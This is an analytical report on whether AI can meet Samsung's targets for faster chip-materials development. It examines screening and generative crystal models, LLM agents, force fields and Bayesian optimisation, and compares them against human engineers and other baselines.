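Calculating each region separately is difficult because the regions affect one another. For example, two equal blocks of the same material might sit side by side, with one outer face at 80°C and the other at 20°C. To calculate each block separately, an engineer has to guess the temperature where they meet. A guess of 60°C gives a drop of 20 degrees across the first block and 40 across the second, so twice as much heat would leave the join as reaches it, which is impossible once temperatures have settled. Lowering the guess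 to 50°C makes both drops 30 degrees, and the heat flows match. Samsung's method applies the same principle to many regions at once. According to Design & Reuse, the regions exchange information across their boundaries until there is one consistent solution for the whole area.

Splitting the problem saves work because the computation a conventional method needs often grows faster than the size of the problem. If it grows with the square of the number of points, each of 100 equal regions takes a ten-thousandth of the original work, and all of them together take a hundredth. If it takes ten rounds of solving the regions and exchanging results before the solutions match, the total is a tenth of the original work. That tenfold saving is far short of a factor of 4,000, so most of the gain in this example would have to come from elsewhere. One likely source is the AI model, which predicts how a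 region responds without solving the equations from scratch. Another is the graphics processor, which can handle many regions at once.

Samsung also simplifies what is inside the regions. A chip's wiring layers contain far too many fine metal lines to model individually, so the AI predicts the properties of a uniform block that would behave in the same way. A plain average of the materials' properties is not enough, because the arrangement of the materials also matters. For example, copper conducts heat roughly 300 times as well as silicon dioxide. A stack of equal layers of the two conducts about half as well as pure copper along the layers, but only about twice as well as pure silicon dioxide across them. Real wiring is much less regular, which makes its effective properties harder to work out and a trained model more useful.

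The 4,000-fold speedup overstates the AI's contribution, because the switch to graphics processors also helped. Lee said the gain required both better algorithms and better hardware. Running the conventional calculation on the same graphics processors would show how much the AI contributes. 박's report gives no figure for accuracy, and the speedup does not appear to include the computing needed to prepare the model. If training required 100 day-long conventional simulations, the group would have to replace more than 100 such runs before it saved any computing.

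Even if the full factor is real, it applies to devices and packages (the assemblies that hold one or more chips) made from materials whose properties engineers already know, because the simulation needs each material's heat conductivity and stiffness as inputs. It can show that a proposed insulator would make a chip overheat, so engineers can drop that insulator early, but it cannot propose an insulator, predict its k or work out how to grow it. The same limit applies to a still larger speedup reported in March 2026. *Korean media* (2026), a summary of a Seoul Economic Daily article, describes a model by Samsung, Nvidia and the Georgia Institute of Technology that analyses a new type of flash memory more than 10,000 times faster than existing models. That model also predicts how a device will perform, so somebody must choose the material first.

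### The company-wide programme

Choi's target is part of a much broader effort. In a New Year message, Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, called for AI in every part of the business, from research to marketing. In a report on the Samsung AI Forum of 30 September 2026, 황 wrote that the group was introducing AI into eight business processes, including development, purchasing and manufacturing, and that Samsung Electronics aimed to convert its production sites into AI-driven factories by 2030. The company is also expanding its computing power. NVIDIA (2025) announced plans with Samsung for an "AI factory" that would combine Nvidia's computing platforms with Samsung's chip manufacturing.

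In March 2026, Samsung said that the programme's AI software had cut the time to design certain analogue circuits by about 50%, and linked the work to HBM4, the fast memory that sits next to AI processors. The software chooses transistor sizes and predicts which layouts will break the manufacturing rules. The claim comes from a press statement that doesn't describe a baseline, but it concerns work for a named product and is more concrete than anything Samsung has said about AI and materials. Circuit design is also an easier problem than materials development, because a designer can simulate a new layout with well-tested models of existing transistors, while a materials team often has no reliable model of the film it wants to make.

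### The missing example

The most convincing evidence for the target would be a named material that Samsung found with AI and put into production, with start and end dates and a similar earlier project for comparison. No such material appears in these papers, talks and statements. Koo's October 2026 talk, which covered porous SiOC, ruthenium and IGZO, was an obvious place to mention one, but 황's report of it does not credit AI with any of the three. SAIT and its partners published good measurements of carbon-treated ruthenium in August 2026, but the material is still a research result, so it would have no production date even if AI had helped find it.

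The lack of a public example could have innocent explanations. Chipmakers rarely reveal the exact composition of their films or the precursors they buy, and Samsung would have little reason to publicise a material that gave it an advantage. Samsung may also have had too little time. A project that began in November 2023, when the Synbot paper appeared, would have finished in November 2025 if it took two years, but would run until November 2028 if it took five. The AI tools may therefore work even without a public example. The absence would be harder to explain if Samsung had already been completing materials projects in two years by 2023, but Choi did not claim that.

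A single example would also need to be compared with a similar material, since some materials need much less testing than others. Two dielectrics for successive generations of DRAM would make a good pair, especially if both projects ended at the same stage and Samsung also disclosed the failed attempts. Samsung should have the records to make this comparison if its teams noted when each project started.

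## Computer studies: predicting and proposing candidate materials

A company can reach only one of Samsung's three targets, the number of candidates, without laboratory work. A computer can lengthen the list of candidates in two ways. Screening removes unsuitable compounds from an existing database, while a generative model proposes molecules or crystals that no database contains. Published academic work on both methods shows that the list is easy to lengthen, but that few of its entries may be worth making.

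### Screening a long list

A search for a new DRAM capacitor material might filter a database by stability, band gap, dielectric constant (k) and ease of synthesis. The stability filter compares the compound's energy, calculated using DFT or a force field, to the lowest energy the same atoms could have as a mixture of other compounds. The difference is called the energy above the hull. If it is zero, no such mixture is more stable than the compound. Researchers commonly accept values up to 0.1 electronvolts per atom because chemists can often make slightly unstable materials.

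The next filter removes materials with a small band gap, which would leak current. *Expanding the extreme-k dielectric materials space through physics-validated generative reasoning* (Hridoy, Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) reports that standard DFT underestimates the gaps of insulating oxides by about 40%. A strict cut-off therefore discards some good insulators, and loosening it to keep them lets in poor ones.

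A high k comes mostly from charged atoms that shift in an electric field. Each vibration of the crystal adds to k in proportion to Z²/ω², where Z is the effective charge that the vibration moves and ω is its frequency. Loosely held atoms vibrate slowly, which gives a high k. If they are held too loosely, the crystal distorts into a different structure. In the calculation, ω becomes imaginary and the formula no longer gives a meaningful k. The highest values therefore occur close to this instability, where small errors matter most. Hridoy and colleagues found that the instability was the most common reason their candidates failed.

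Ease of synthesis is the least developed filter. A program can check whether anyone has made a compound, but predicting whether a new one can be synthesized is harder. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), a review, describes such prediction as an emerging topic. Chip films must also meet stricter requirements than powders, because they need a suitable precursor and must form at a temperature that the rest of the chip can survive.

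Even accurate filters produce lists of mostly unusable compounds when usable ones are rare. Suppose a database holds 100,000 compounds, of which 20 would make a usable capacitor film. If the filters keep 90% of the usable compounds and 1% of the others, the resulting list contains 18 usable compounds and about 1,000 unusable ones. A chemist who picks one at random from that list has less than a 2% chance of choosing a usable compound.

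| Unusable compounds that pass | Candidates on the list | Usable ones | Chance that a pick is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,017 | 18 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1,018 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 18 | 15% |

Loosening the filters from 1% to 5% produces almost enough candidates to meet Samsung's target but adds no usable materials. Tightening them to 0.1%, which would require a much better model, cuts the list by almost 90% and makes each candidate over eight times as likely to work. A company that improved its AI could therefore end up with fewer candidates.

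A second screen of the same accuracy would leave about 16 usable compounds and 10 unusable ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice, the mistakes often overlap. For example, if both screens assume a perfect crystal, a material that leaks through its defects will pass both.

### Agents that run the search

In 2026, two groups used a language model for most of such a search. Hridoy and colleagues' system, DielecMIND, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose dielectrics. In the better of its two versions, software picks four chemically similar compounds from 3,646 known materials. GPT-5 uses these compounds and design rules for raising k to propose three new formulas, then writes out a crystal structure for the most promising one. Another program rejects the proposed material if the Materials Project, a large public database, already lists it.

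The researchers used DFT to check 60 proposals from this version, and five (8.3%) met the target. The best, Ba₂TiHfO₆, has a computed k of 637. The simpler version, which had no clustering and fewer design rules, produced no high-k material in 60 attempts. When the team instead swapped elements in known compounds by fixed rules, it found only two working dielectrics, with k of about 39 and 16.

Each proposal cost about 25 cents and took under three minutes. Going from 60 proposals to 300 would add about $60 and 11 hours, plus the DFT checks. A university group could easily afford this.

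The quality of the five candidates is less certain. Hridoy and colleagues rank materials by k multiplied by band gap, so a very high k can make up for a gap that is too small. The computed gap of Ba₂TiHfO₆ is 2.43 electronvolts, which is smaller than titanium dioxide's 3.0, and titanium dioxide is already prone to leakage because of its small gap. Correcting for DFT's usual error would raise the figure to about 4, but only a measurement could establish the true gap, and nobody made any of the five for the study.

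Each of the five formulas is also the sum of two or three long-known compounds. Ba₂TiHfO₆ is barium titanate plus barium hafnate, and PbSrTi₂O₆ is lead titanate plus strontium titanate. Compounds of this family often mix at random when heated together, which might produce a familiar mixture instead of the orderly crystal in the calculation. The database check could not detect this because it only looked for existing entries.

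In *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) automated more of the work, though for carbon capture instead of chips. Their agent, DREAMS, looked for porous crystals that absorb carbon dioxide from damp flue gas. It retrieved over 400,000 papers, linked them to crystal structures and cleaned up the structures, which left 64,071 crystals from the larger of two databases. Rules about pore size and composition cut these to 6,999. Quick estimates of how strongly each crystal attracts water, carbon dioxide and nitrogen cut them to 638, and slower simulations cut those to 11.

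Established simulation software produced all the numbers, while the language model planned the steps and looked for anomalies in the results. To test DREAMS, the researchers planted errors that triggered no warning. It scored 0.92 at telling faulty batches from sound ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.82 for a simpler agent with the same tools. This is good evidence that an agent can take over much of the routine work of screening materials. A chipmaker could build a similar agent for dielectrics.

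The study's filters can also reject useful materials. CALF-20, which is already used commercially for carbon capture, failed the second filter because it attracts too much water, and it stayed in the study only as a benchmark. In a later simulation, it kept most of its capacity for carbon dioxide up to a relative humidity of about 70%. The final count of 11 would not have shown that the filter had rejected a material that works in industry.

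### Models that propose crystals

The best-known long list of candidates comes from GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. A neural network predicted which crystals would be stable, DFT calculations were used to check the predictions, and the network was then trained on the results. Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *Physics-Grounded Materials Artificial Intelligence for Reliable Materials Discovery* (2026) that GNoME produced more than 2.2 million potentially stable structures. They also cite a critique by the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri, who argued that many such predictions are variants of known structures with little practical use.

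Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in 2025, generates crystals directly using diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to a real crystal's atomic positions, elements and cell shape until the crystal is unrecognisable, and the model learns to reverse each step. To generate a crystal, the model starts from noise and removes a little at a time. Developers can also train it on crystals labelled with a property such as stiffness. A user then supplies the desired value, which steers each step towards structures likely to have it.

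The usual score for such models is the share of structures that are stable, unique and new. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* that MatterGen scores 38.57% with one training set and 22.27% with another. They trained a version on a third set and got 26.9%, or about 2,700 candidates from a run of 10,000. They counted a structure as stable if it lay within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull, and as new if it was not in a collection of about four million structures.

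Some groups therefore filter the output before they spend computing time on DFT. *Introducing physics-informed generative models for targeting structural novelty* (2025) describes a procedure that checks candidates in batches of 10,000 for realistic distances between atoms, a combination of elements absent from the training data, sensible packing, and atomic surroundings varied enough to suggest a new structure.

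Researchers have also synthesised one of MatterGen's proposals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. But according to a later reanalysis, summarised in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), the product belongs to a known family of disordered mixtures with the rutile structure. If that is right, the only MatterGen proposal tested by synthesis was not a new compound.

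### Disordered, known or impossible to make

In a disordered crystal, two or more elements are spread at random over the same set of positions. Most generative models must assign one specific element to each position, so they produce one of the many possible regular patterns. A database search finds no match for that pattern and counts it as new. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) found many such cases in the output of leading generative models and in existing databases, including GNoME's.

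Better software can reduce the problem. *Dis-GEN* (2025) presents a generative model for disordered crystals that lets several elements share a position. Models that build in the crystal's symmetry are also less likely to rediscover known families. A chipmaker may not care much about novelty, since a known compound that nobody has tried as a thin film is a good candidate, and there is often already a recipe for making it. Disorder still matters to Samsung because the computed band gap and k are for the ordered crystal, and those of the random mixture may be different.

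Other proposals are new only in that one element has replaced another in a familiar structure. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) describes a test for this. The test takes crystals from the training data that resemble the generated one, swaps in the generated crystal's elements and lets the atoms settle. If the result matches the generated crystal, a chemist could have reached it without a generative model.

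The simplest way to avoid proposing crystals that nobody can make is to search among existing ones, as DREAMS did. Staying close to existing records may also improve the odds of success. Hridoy and colleagues compare their 8.3% with 15.8% for a method that considers only Materials Project compounds whose k nobody had computed. However, two other methods of that kind reached only 5% and 5.8%, so the advantage is not consistent.

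### A stress test with a real crystal

Zhang and colleagues, in a project led from Princeton University, tested generative models on a crystal they had found by traditional means, GdNiSn₄. To make it, they heated gadolinium and nickel in a large excess of tin to 1,000°C and cooled the melt slowly. They then used X-rays to determine the crystal's structure. They also made LuNiSn₄, with lutetium in place of gadolinium, and found the same structure.

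The structure alternates between two kinds of slab, one of gadolinium and tin, the other of nickel and tin. Chemists knew both slabs from other compounds but had never reported this combination. Zhang and colleagues compared its geometry with two large databases and found no equivalent. A desktop computer can prepare about 170,000 structures for this comparison in 35 minutes, so developers could easily run the check before calling a generated crystal new.

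The crystal is a fair target because it is stable. DFT places GdNiSn₄ exactly on the hull and LuNiSn₄ only 0.003 electronvolts per atom above it. It is also a difficult target because its conventional repeating cell contains 48 atoms, and the usual training sets include only cells with up to 20 atoms. The team therefore used versions of the models trained on cells with up to 52.

MatterGen received only the formula. A second model, DiffCSP++, also received the number of atoms, the crystal's symmetry and the type of site that each atom occupies. This assignment of atoms to sites is one of 465,335 that the symmetry allows. Each model generated 10,000 structures per compound, and the team compared them with the real crystal at three levels of strictness.

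| Model | Compound | Standard matches | Loose matches | Very loose matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | GdNiSn₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MatterGen | LuNiSn₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DiffCSP++ | GdNiSn₄ | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| DiffCSP++ | LuNiSn₄ | 0 | 13 | 18 |

Zero matches in 10,000 attempts means the true match rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Even the closest structures from DiffCSP++ had cell angles wrong by about 15 degrees.

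Zhang and colleagues stress that the models might still find the crystal with more attempts, and that structure prediction in general has not failed. They also compared the structures as generated. Letting the atoms settle first might have turned some of the loose matches into good ones. The test covers only one structure type. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may do better.

The result nevertheless shows a limit of the usual score, which is based only on what a model generates and so cannot detect what it misses. The MatterGen version that failed here is the one with a rate of 26.9% for stable, unique and new structures, yet it missed a real crystal that also meets that definition.

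The work also revealed an error in the data. An earlier report had described LuNiSn₄ as more symmetrical than it is, with some tin atoms impossibly close together. The Materials Project lists several related compounds with the wrong structure. Its calculations could not correct the mistake because they let the atoms move only in ways that preserved the starting symmetry. A company with accurate measurements of its own could avoid some of these errors.

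The proposed remedy is to teach models how chemists reason about stacking known units, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the crystal. Samsung needs this less urgently, because ruthenium and rutile titanium dioxide, two of the leading chip candidates, have long-known structures, and their difficulties lie in the films.

### From perfect crystals to films

According to the 2025 review, most generative models are limited to perfect crystals, although doping (adding small amounts of another element), disorder, defects and grain structure influence or even determine the properties that matter in use. Jang and colleagues' two titanium dioxide films differed 80-fold in leakage, but a screen based on formula and crystal structure would have given them the same score.

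The models in *Deep-Learning-Accelerated Dopant Selection for High-k HfO2 Dielectrics* (Masroor, Gu and colleagues, 2026) are somewhat closer to real films. They represent hafnium oxide with added aluminium, silicon or yttrium as small repeating blocks whose atoms are arranged to imitate a random mixture as closely as possible. Stability, band gap and k did not improve together, so the best additive depends on the use, and the number of "promising" candidates depends on which property is given priority.

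Many chip films are amorphous, meaning their atoms have no repeating order, so no single small block can represent the film. Researchers instead simulate melting and cooling a block of hundreds of atoms, repeat this several times and average the results. DFT is usually too slow for this, so they use machine-learned force fields.

Wines and Choudhary tested 16 general-purpose force fields on 104 materials common in chips, with DFT as the reference. Nearly all could reproduce the structure of amorphous silicon. The models predicted the size of a crystal's repeating cell well but were less accurate for defects. The best had an average error of 0.36 electronvolts in the energy needed to remove an atom. Because the number of missing atoms depends exponentially on this energy, an error of that size changes the expected number at 450°C about 300-fold. Every model was extremely poor at predicting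 how strongly two materials stick together, and none was trained on interfaces. Adhesion is one of the properties Koo named as a problem for low-k films.

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. *Amorphous materials as a frontier challenge for universal interatomic potentials* (Fragapane and Deringer, 2026) tested 41 of them on 934 amorphous structures of carbon, silicon, silicon dioxide, a battery material and a memory material. It reports each model's error as a percentage of the natural spread of the values, so 100% is no better than always guessing the average. The best model stayed below 15% on all five materials. The worst reached about 3,000% for the energy of silicon dioxide, while a model with the same architecture but different training data reached 2.3%. Training data therefore seems to matter more than architecture.

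Fragapane and Deringer compared several generations of one model family in full simulations and found that low errors did not guarantee realistic behaviour, much as SAIT found in its own benchmark. The version with the smallest errors produced some of the least realistic structures, and the memory material in its simulations did not fully crystallise, although it should have. Some models predicted a negative stiffness for amorphous carbon, which is physically impossible.

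Extra training on the material being simulated partly helped. Training on only four structures of silicon dioxide cut one model's energy error more than fivefold. Training on 112 structures of the memory material made its simulated crystallisation speed realistic. But one of three retrained carbon models filled the material with impossible clusters of atoms, even though its numerical errors were about the same as the other two models'. Engineers would therefore have to inspect the simulated film itself before trusting a retrained model.

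### Growing a film in a simulation

Kim, Moon and colleagues, whose work Samsung Display partly funded, give a full example of such retraining. They wanted to simulate how silicon dioxide grows from plasma fragments, namely single oxygen atoms and SiH₂O, which comes from the silicon-bearing gas. They started with SevenNet-0, a general model trained mostly on crystals. It predicts the energy E from the positions of the atoms, and the force on each atom is the negative slope of that energy, F = −dE/dx. The model described solid silicon dioxide well, but it gave SiH₂O the wrong shape and made large errors on surfaces during reactions.

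The team corrected it in a loop:

1. Simulate fragments hitting a small surface of 100 to 200 atoms, using the current model.
2. Recalculate snapshots with DFT, and keep those where the model's energy is off by more than 0.005 electronvolts per atom or a force by more than 0.5 electronvolts per ångström (a tenth of a nanometre).
3. Retrain the original model on all the snapshots collected so far, so that a weighted sum of its errors in energy, force and stress becomes as small as possible.
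4. Repeat under new conditions.

Three rounds of simulations covered different mixtures of fragments and then the heating of the finished film. The team ran these simulations hotter than the later ones so that the training data would include more unusual arrangements. It needed only 1,579 snapshots, about 1% of the number in SAIT's hafnium oxide set. The average error fell to 0.0015 electronvolts per atom in energy and 0.05 electronvolts per ångström in force.

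To grow a film, the simulation releases one fragment above the surface, follows every atom for 20 trillionths of a second, then releases the next. In the most oxygen-rich case, growing a film about a nanometre thick takes 1,680 fragments and about 80 million time steps, including periods of heating. SAIT's DFT calculations on 96 atoms of hafnium oxide take seven minutes per step. At that speed, one processor would need about a thousand years to simulate the film.

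Adding oxygen brought the film closer to the right composition up to a ratio of two oxygen atoms per SiH₂O, but adding more changed the composition little. The films still contained too much hydrogen, because neighbouring silicon–OH groups had not joined up and released water. Fast-moving fragments also etched the film. Kim, Moon and colleagues therefore recommend a higher temperature and careful control of the plasma power. Of two earlier experiments, the one with more heat and less power gave the better film, which fits this advice.

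An engineer could use such advice to skip some unpromising growth runs, but could not take exact settings from the simulation. To compare it with experiments, the team rescaled the measured gas ratios so that both curves levelled off at the same point, so the comparison tests only the shape of the trend. Fragments also arrive far faster in the simulation than in a real chamber, which leaves little time for slow changes in the film. The team partly made up for this with short periods at 1,700 kelvin. A new precursor with large organic groups would involve many more reactions and probably require more training data. This kind of simulation adds no candidate materials, so any benefit would count towards Samsung's target for fewer experiments.

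### A more useful number than candidates

Because candidates are so easy to produce, a better measure of Samsung's AI would be its hit rate, the share of candidates that meet the company's preset limits on k and leakage when grown as films in test capacitors. To show that AI made the difference, Samsung would also need the hit rate for candidates its experts chose without AI, with the same number of attempts to grow each film.

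Comparing the experts' picks with the AI's requires testing many materials. If the experts' hit rate were 5% and the AI's 20%, Samsung would need to test about 75 candidates from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single project is unlikely to test that many, but combining the records of several might provide enough.

Hit rates do not count the good materials that a system overlooks, as DREAMS would have overlooked CALF-20. Samsung could check for such misses without growing any films. It could take the materials that already work in its chips, and their close relatives, out of the training data and see how many of the working materials the system ranks near the top.

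## Laboratory studies: how many experiments AI saves

Many laboratories have reported cutting the number of experiments they needed by 80% or more. Most of them used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings for each experiment, and compared it with choosing at random. Samsung's engineers presumably don't choose at random, and the saving is much smaller in the few comparisons with skilled people.

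### How Bayesian optimisation works

Suppose an engineer is looking for the deposition settings that give a film the highest k. Each film takes half a day, so testing every combination is impractical. Bayesian optimisation replaces the full survey with a loop:

1. Grow a few films at widely spaced settings and measure them.
2. Fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the result at every untried setting and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the tested settings.
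3. Score the untried settings with an acquisition function, a formula that favours good predictions and large uncertainties.
4. Grow the film with the highest score, measure it and refit the surrogate.
5. Stop when a film meets the target, when no setting offers a worthwhile gain or when the budget runs out.

A common acquisition function is the expected improvement:

EI = (μ − f\*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f\*)/σ

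Here μ is the predicted result, σ its uncertainty and f\* the best result so far. Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. EI is the average amount by which the next film would beat the best one, counting a failure to beat it as zero.

For example, an engineer might tune the temperature and the precursor pulse time for a hypothetical oxide. The first three films have a k of 50 (200°C, 1 second), 80 (300°C, 1 second) and 60 (250°C, 3 seconds). The surrogate starts from the assumption that k is 60, give or take 20, and that results 50°C or one second apart have a correlation of 0.61. A Gaussian process then gives these figures for four possible next films:

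| Next film | Predicted k | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310°C, 1 second | 80.2 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 350°C, 1 second | 73.1 | 15.8 | 3.4 |
| 300°C, 2 seconds | 71.9 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| 150°C, 3 seconds | 58.9 | 19.8 | 1.4 |

The film at 310°C has the highest predicted k, but it is so similar to one the engineer has already grown that it is very unlikely to be much better. The software therefore picks 350°C, where the predicted k is lower but a large gain is more likely. Suppose the film grown at 350°C has a k of only 65. When the software refits its model, the expected improvement at 310°C drops to 0.3, because the bad result makes any gain in that direction less likely. The longer pulse at 300°C still has an expected improvement of 2.6, so the software picks it next.

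The method saves experiments because similar settings usually give similar results, so each film also helps predict the results at nearby settings. It works less well where results change abruptly. If the precursor began to decompose at 320°C, the surrogate would predict a gradual decline in quality instead of a sudden drop, and the engineer would have to make extra films to locate the drop.

The traditional alternative is a grid, which tests every combination of the chosen levels. Pan and Lei (2025), in *Investigation and Optimization of Process Parameters on Growth Rate*, used this design to study four settings for growing aluminium oxide by ALD: temperature, gas flow, pulse time and purge time. Only temperature had a statistically significant effect on the growth rate by itself. A grid with three levels for each of four settings takes 81 films, and if only one setting matters, most of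 them are near-repeats. With a surrogate model, researchers can detect this early and concentrate on temperature.

### The acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number needed with AI. The share of experiments saved is 1 − 1/factor, so Samsung's 80% corresponds to a factor of 5.

The number of experiments AI saves can depend heavily on the method it is compared with. Suppose 2% of all settings give a good enough film, and Bayesian optimisation finds one after 10 films. If settings are chosen at random, the chance that n films all miss is 0.98ⁿ, so it takes 35 films to have a better than even chance of finding a good one. A complete 10-by-10 grid takes 100 films, and an experienced engineer might need 12.

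| Reference method | Films needed | Acceleration factor | Experiments saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 35 | 3.5 | 71% |
| Complete grid | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Experienced engineer | 12 | 1.2 | 17% |

The AI does equally well in all three rows, so a claim of 80% fewer experiments means little without knowing which method the AI was compared with, and Samsung has not named one.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, surveyed the published comparisons. They list 33 acceleration factors between 1.3 and 100, with a median of 6, equivalent to 83% fewer experiments. Just over half, 17 of the 33, exceed 5. On these numbers, Samsung's target looks ordinary. Sorting the list by reference method gives a different impression:

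| Reference method | Comparisons | Median factor | Experiments saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or similar evenly spread design | 6 | 35 | 97% |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 85% |
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 80% |
| Human | 1 | 1.3 | 23% |

The remaining entry compares random search with a human and involves no AI. The groups cover different problems, which may explain some of the gap between them. But the only comparison between AI and a person gives by far the smallest saving. It used a computer model of a synthesis with one setting, temperature, and experts needed 13 or 14 trials while the software needed 10. People find a problem with one setting easy. Adesiji and colleagues found that acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of settings, and deposition usually has at least four settings.

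The factor of 100 comes from a simulation, based on real measurements, of a search for palladium films that conduct well and need little heating. In the simulation, 100 films chosen by the software gave results as good as 10,000 chosen at random. No laboratory would grow 10,000 random films, so the factor overstates how many experiments the software would save in practice.

The factor also depends on the target. In one project, which optimised the toughness of a mechanical structure, the software was 18 times as efficient as a grid at reaching the grid's best result, and 56 times as efficient at reaching the software's own best result.

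Only seven of the 33 factors come from new physical experiments. Another 19 come from replaying old data, in which the software picks a setting and the researchers look up the result in a table of past measurements. Researchers can easily repeat a replay hundreds of times, which averages out luck, but the software can choose only settings that somebody has already tested. The other seven rely on computer models. There may also be publication bias, because a group with a disappointing factor has less reason to publish it. Of 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues found on self-driving laboratories, only about 40% reported a benchmark.

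The survey also describes a replay with 50 expert chemists, which is more informative about human performance. The chemists and the software searched a ten-dimensional space for the reaction conditions with the highest yield. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the software's. By the fifteenth, the software was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists did.

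### Engineers against algorithms on a simulated etch

The same pattern appeared in a contest on a chipmaking problem. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) describe a game they built at Lam Research, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with a plasma. They chose settings such as pressure, power and gas flows, and a simulator returned six measurements of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch, in line with real costs. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

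Of the six process engineers who played, the best had more than seven years' experience and reached the target for $105,000. Three Bayesian algorithms then made 100 attempts each, starting with 32 widely spread recipes and no other knowledge. Only 13 of the 300 attempts reached the target for less than the expert had. The team let one of the others continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

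The results improved when the expert went first, then gave an algorithm a narrower range of settings to search. If the handover came too early, the algorithm had too little information, and the work usually cost more than it did with the expert alone. If it came too late, the expert had already spent money on many small adjustments that the algorithm could have made more efficiently. With the best timing and the best algorithm, the median cost was $52,000, about half the expert's.

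The percentage saved in recipes can differ from the percentage saved in cost, because the engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch and the algorithms tested one. If the expert's batches were of average size, $105,000 paid for about 84 recipes in 21 batches. The $52,000 would cover 42 recipes in batches of four or 26 tested singly, so the combination saved between 50% and 69% of the recipes. That saving is large but below 80%, even with the handover at the ideal moment, which a real team would have to guess. The work may not have taken less calendar time, since testing 26 recipes singly takes more rounds than testing 21 batches.

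The simulator allowed 100 repeats under identical conditions, which no laboratory could afford with real wafers. However, it only approximates a real etch. Gottscho, one of the researchers, described it as "not precisely predictive" in a later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*.

The contest is also old by the standards of AI. The algorithms lost because they had no information about plasmas, which language models get from the scientific literature they are trained on. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) tested such models on simulated ALD. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes the usual goal as finding the shortest gas doses and purges that fill the surface completely. Agents built on models such as OpenAI's o3, which is now well behind the best models, typically found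 good dose times in 10 to 15 experiments.

That was almost ten times fewer than the same researchers' earlier Gaussian-process method needed, although the earlier method also had to tune the purge times. Published studies in which people measured the dose curves by hand used about the same number of data points. The acceleration factor is therefore close to 10 against the older algorithm but close to 1 against ordinary laboratory practice. The simulated task is simple enough that people have little to gain from help. A film with several interacting settings would be a better test of the newer models.

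*Tuning of Atomic Layer Deposition Pulse Time through Physics-Informed Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) builds known physics into the statistical model, so the model does not have to learn everything from measurements. *EPreNet* uses a neural network to predict the shape that etching will produce. An accurate prediction could replace some test wafers, but only for etches similar to those in the network's training data.

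### Tuning real films

*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few comparisons between software and a person on real films. The team, at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, grew gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics, by sputtering. In this method, a plasma knocks atoms off a solid target and onto the wafer. The software adjusted temperature, plasma power, and the flows of argon and oxygen to minimise the Urbach energy, a measure of disorder that a machine can calculate from how the film absorbs light.

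After making seven starting films, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings for the next 59. The 56th film overall was the best, at 182 millielectronvolts, compared with 280 for the best earlier sputtered film. A repeat at the same settings gave 184. The researchers also found that the four settings had largely independent effects, apart from a modest interaction between temperature and oxygen flow. This suggested tuning each setting in turn, then adjusting temperature and oxygen flow together.

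A human experimenter followed the rule without optimisation software and matched the 182 after 65 films. The software therefore saved 14% of the films, an acceleration factor of about 1.2. The experimenter continued to 85 films and reached 163, better than anything the software found, although the software might also have improved if it had continued past 66 films.

The comparison is biased against the software, because the person's rule came from the software's data. Someone without the rule would probably have needed more films, but 56 films would be an 80% saving only if that person had needed 280.

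The saving in time was much larger. The automated system grew and measured seven or eight films a day, compared with about three by hand, so the team estimates 8 working days for the software and 22 for the person. That is a speedup of about 2.7 times, slightly more than the 2.5 Samsung needs for a whole project. Nearly all of it comes from automation, so Samsung could grow films much faster and still miss its target for experiments. The system still needed a person to load the wafers and carry the finished films to the optical instrument.

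The settings also worked on a different substrate without further tuning, which a chipmaker would value. But the team optimised an optical measurement, and the films were so resistive that the team could not measure a current with its test structures. Making a transistor from them would require a new round of experiments on doping.

Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, went as far as building and testing working devices. Their robot, Polybot, coats a surface with a polymer that conducts both electrons and ions, builds a transistor from it and measures the product of the polymer's charge mobility and capacitance. Four settings with several levels each gave 4,320 possible recipes. The robot started with 21 widely spread recipes, and then a Gaussian process with expected improvement chose the next ones.

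The results improved for 12 trials and then stalled. A second program, the AI adviser, monitored the results and compared several types of surrogate on the data so far. It recommended switching to a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The researchers made the switch and also narrowed the range of settings. About 20 trials later, the robot reached the best result of the study, 30% above the Gaussian process's best. The researchers kept the Gaussian process running as a check, and its results continued to decline. This is reasonable evidence that the switch helped, but it comes from a single campaign, and the researchers changed the surrogate and the range of settings together.

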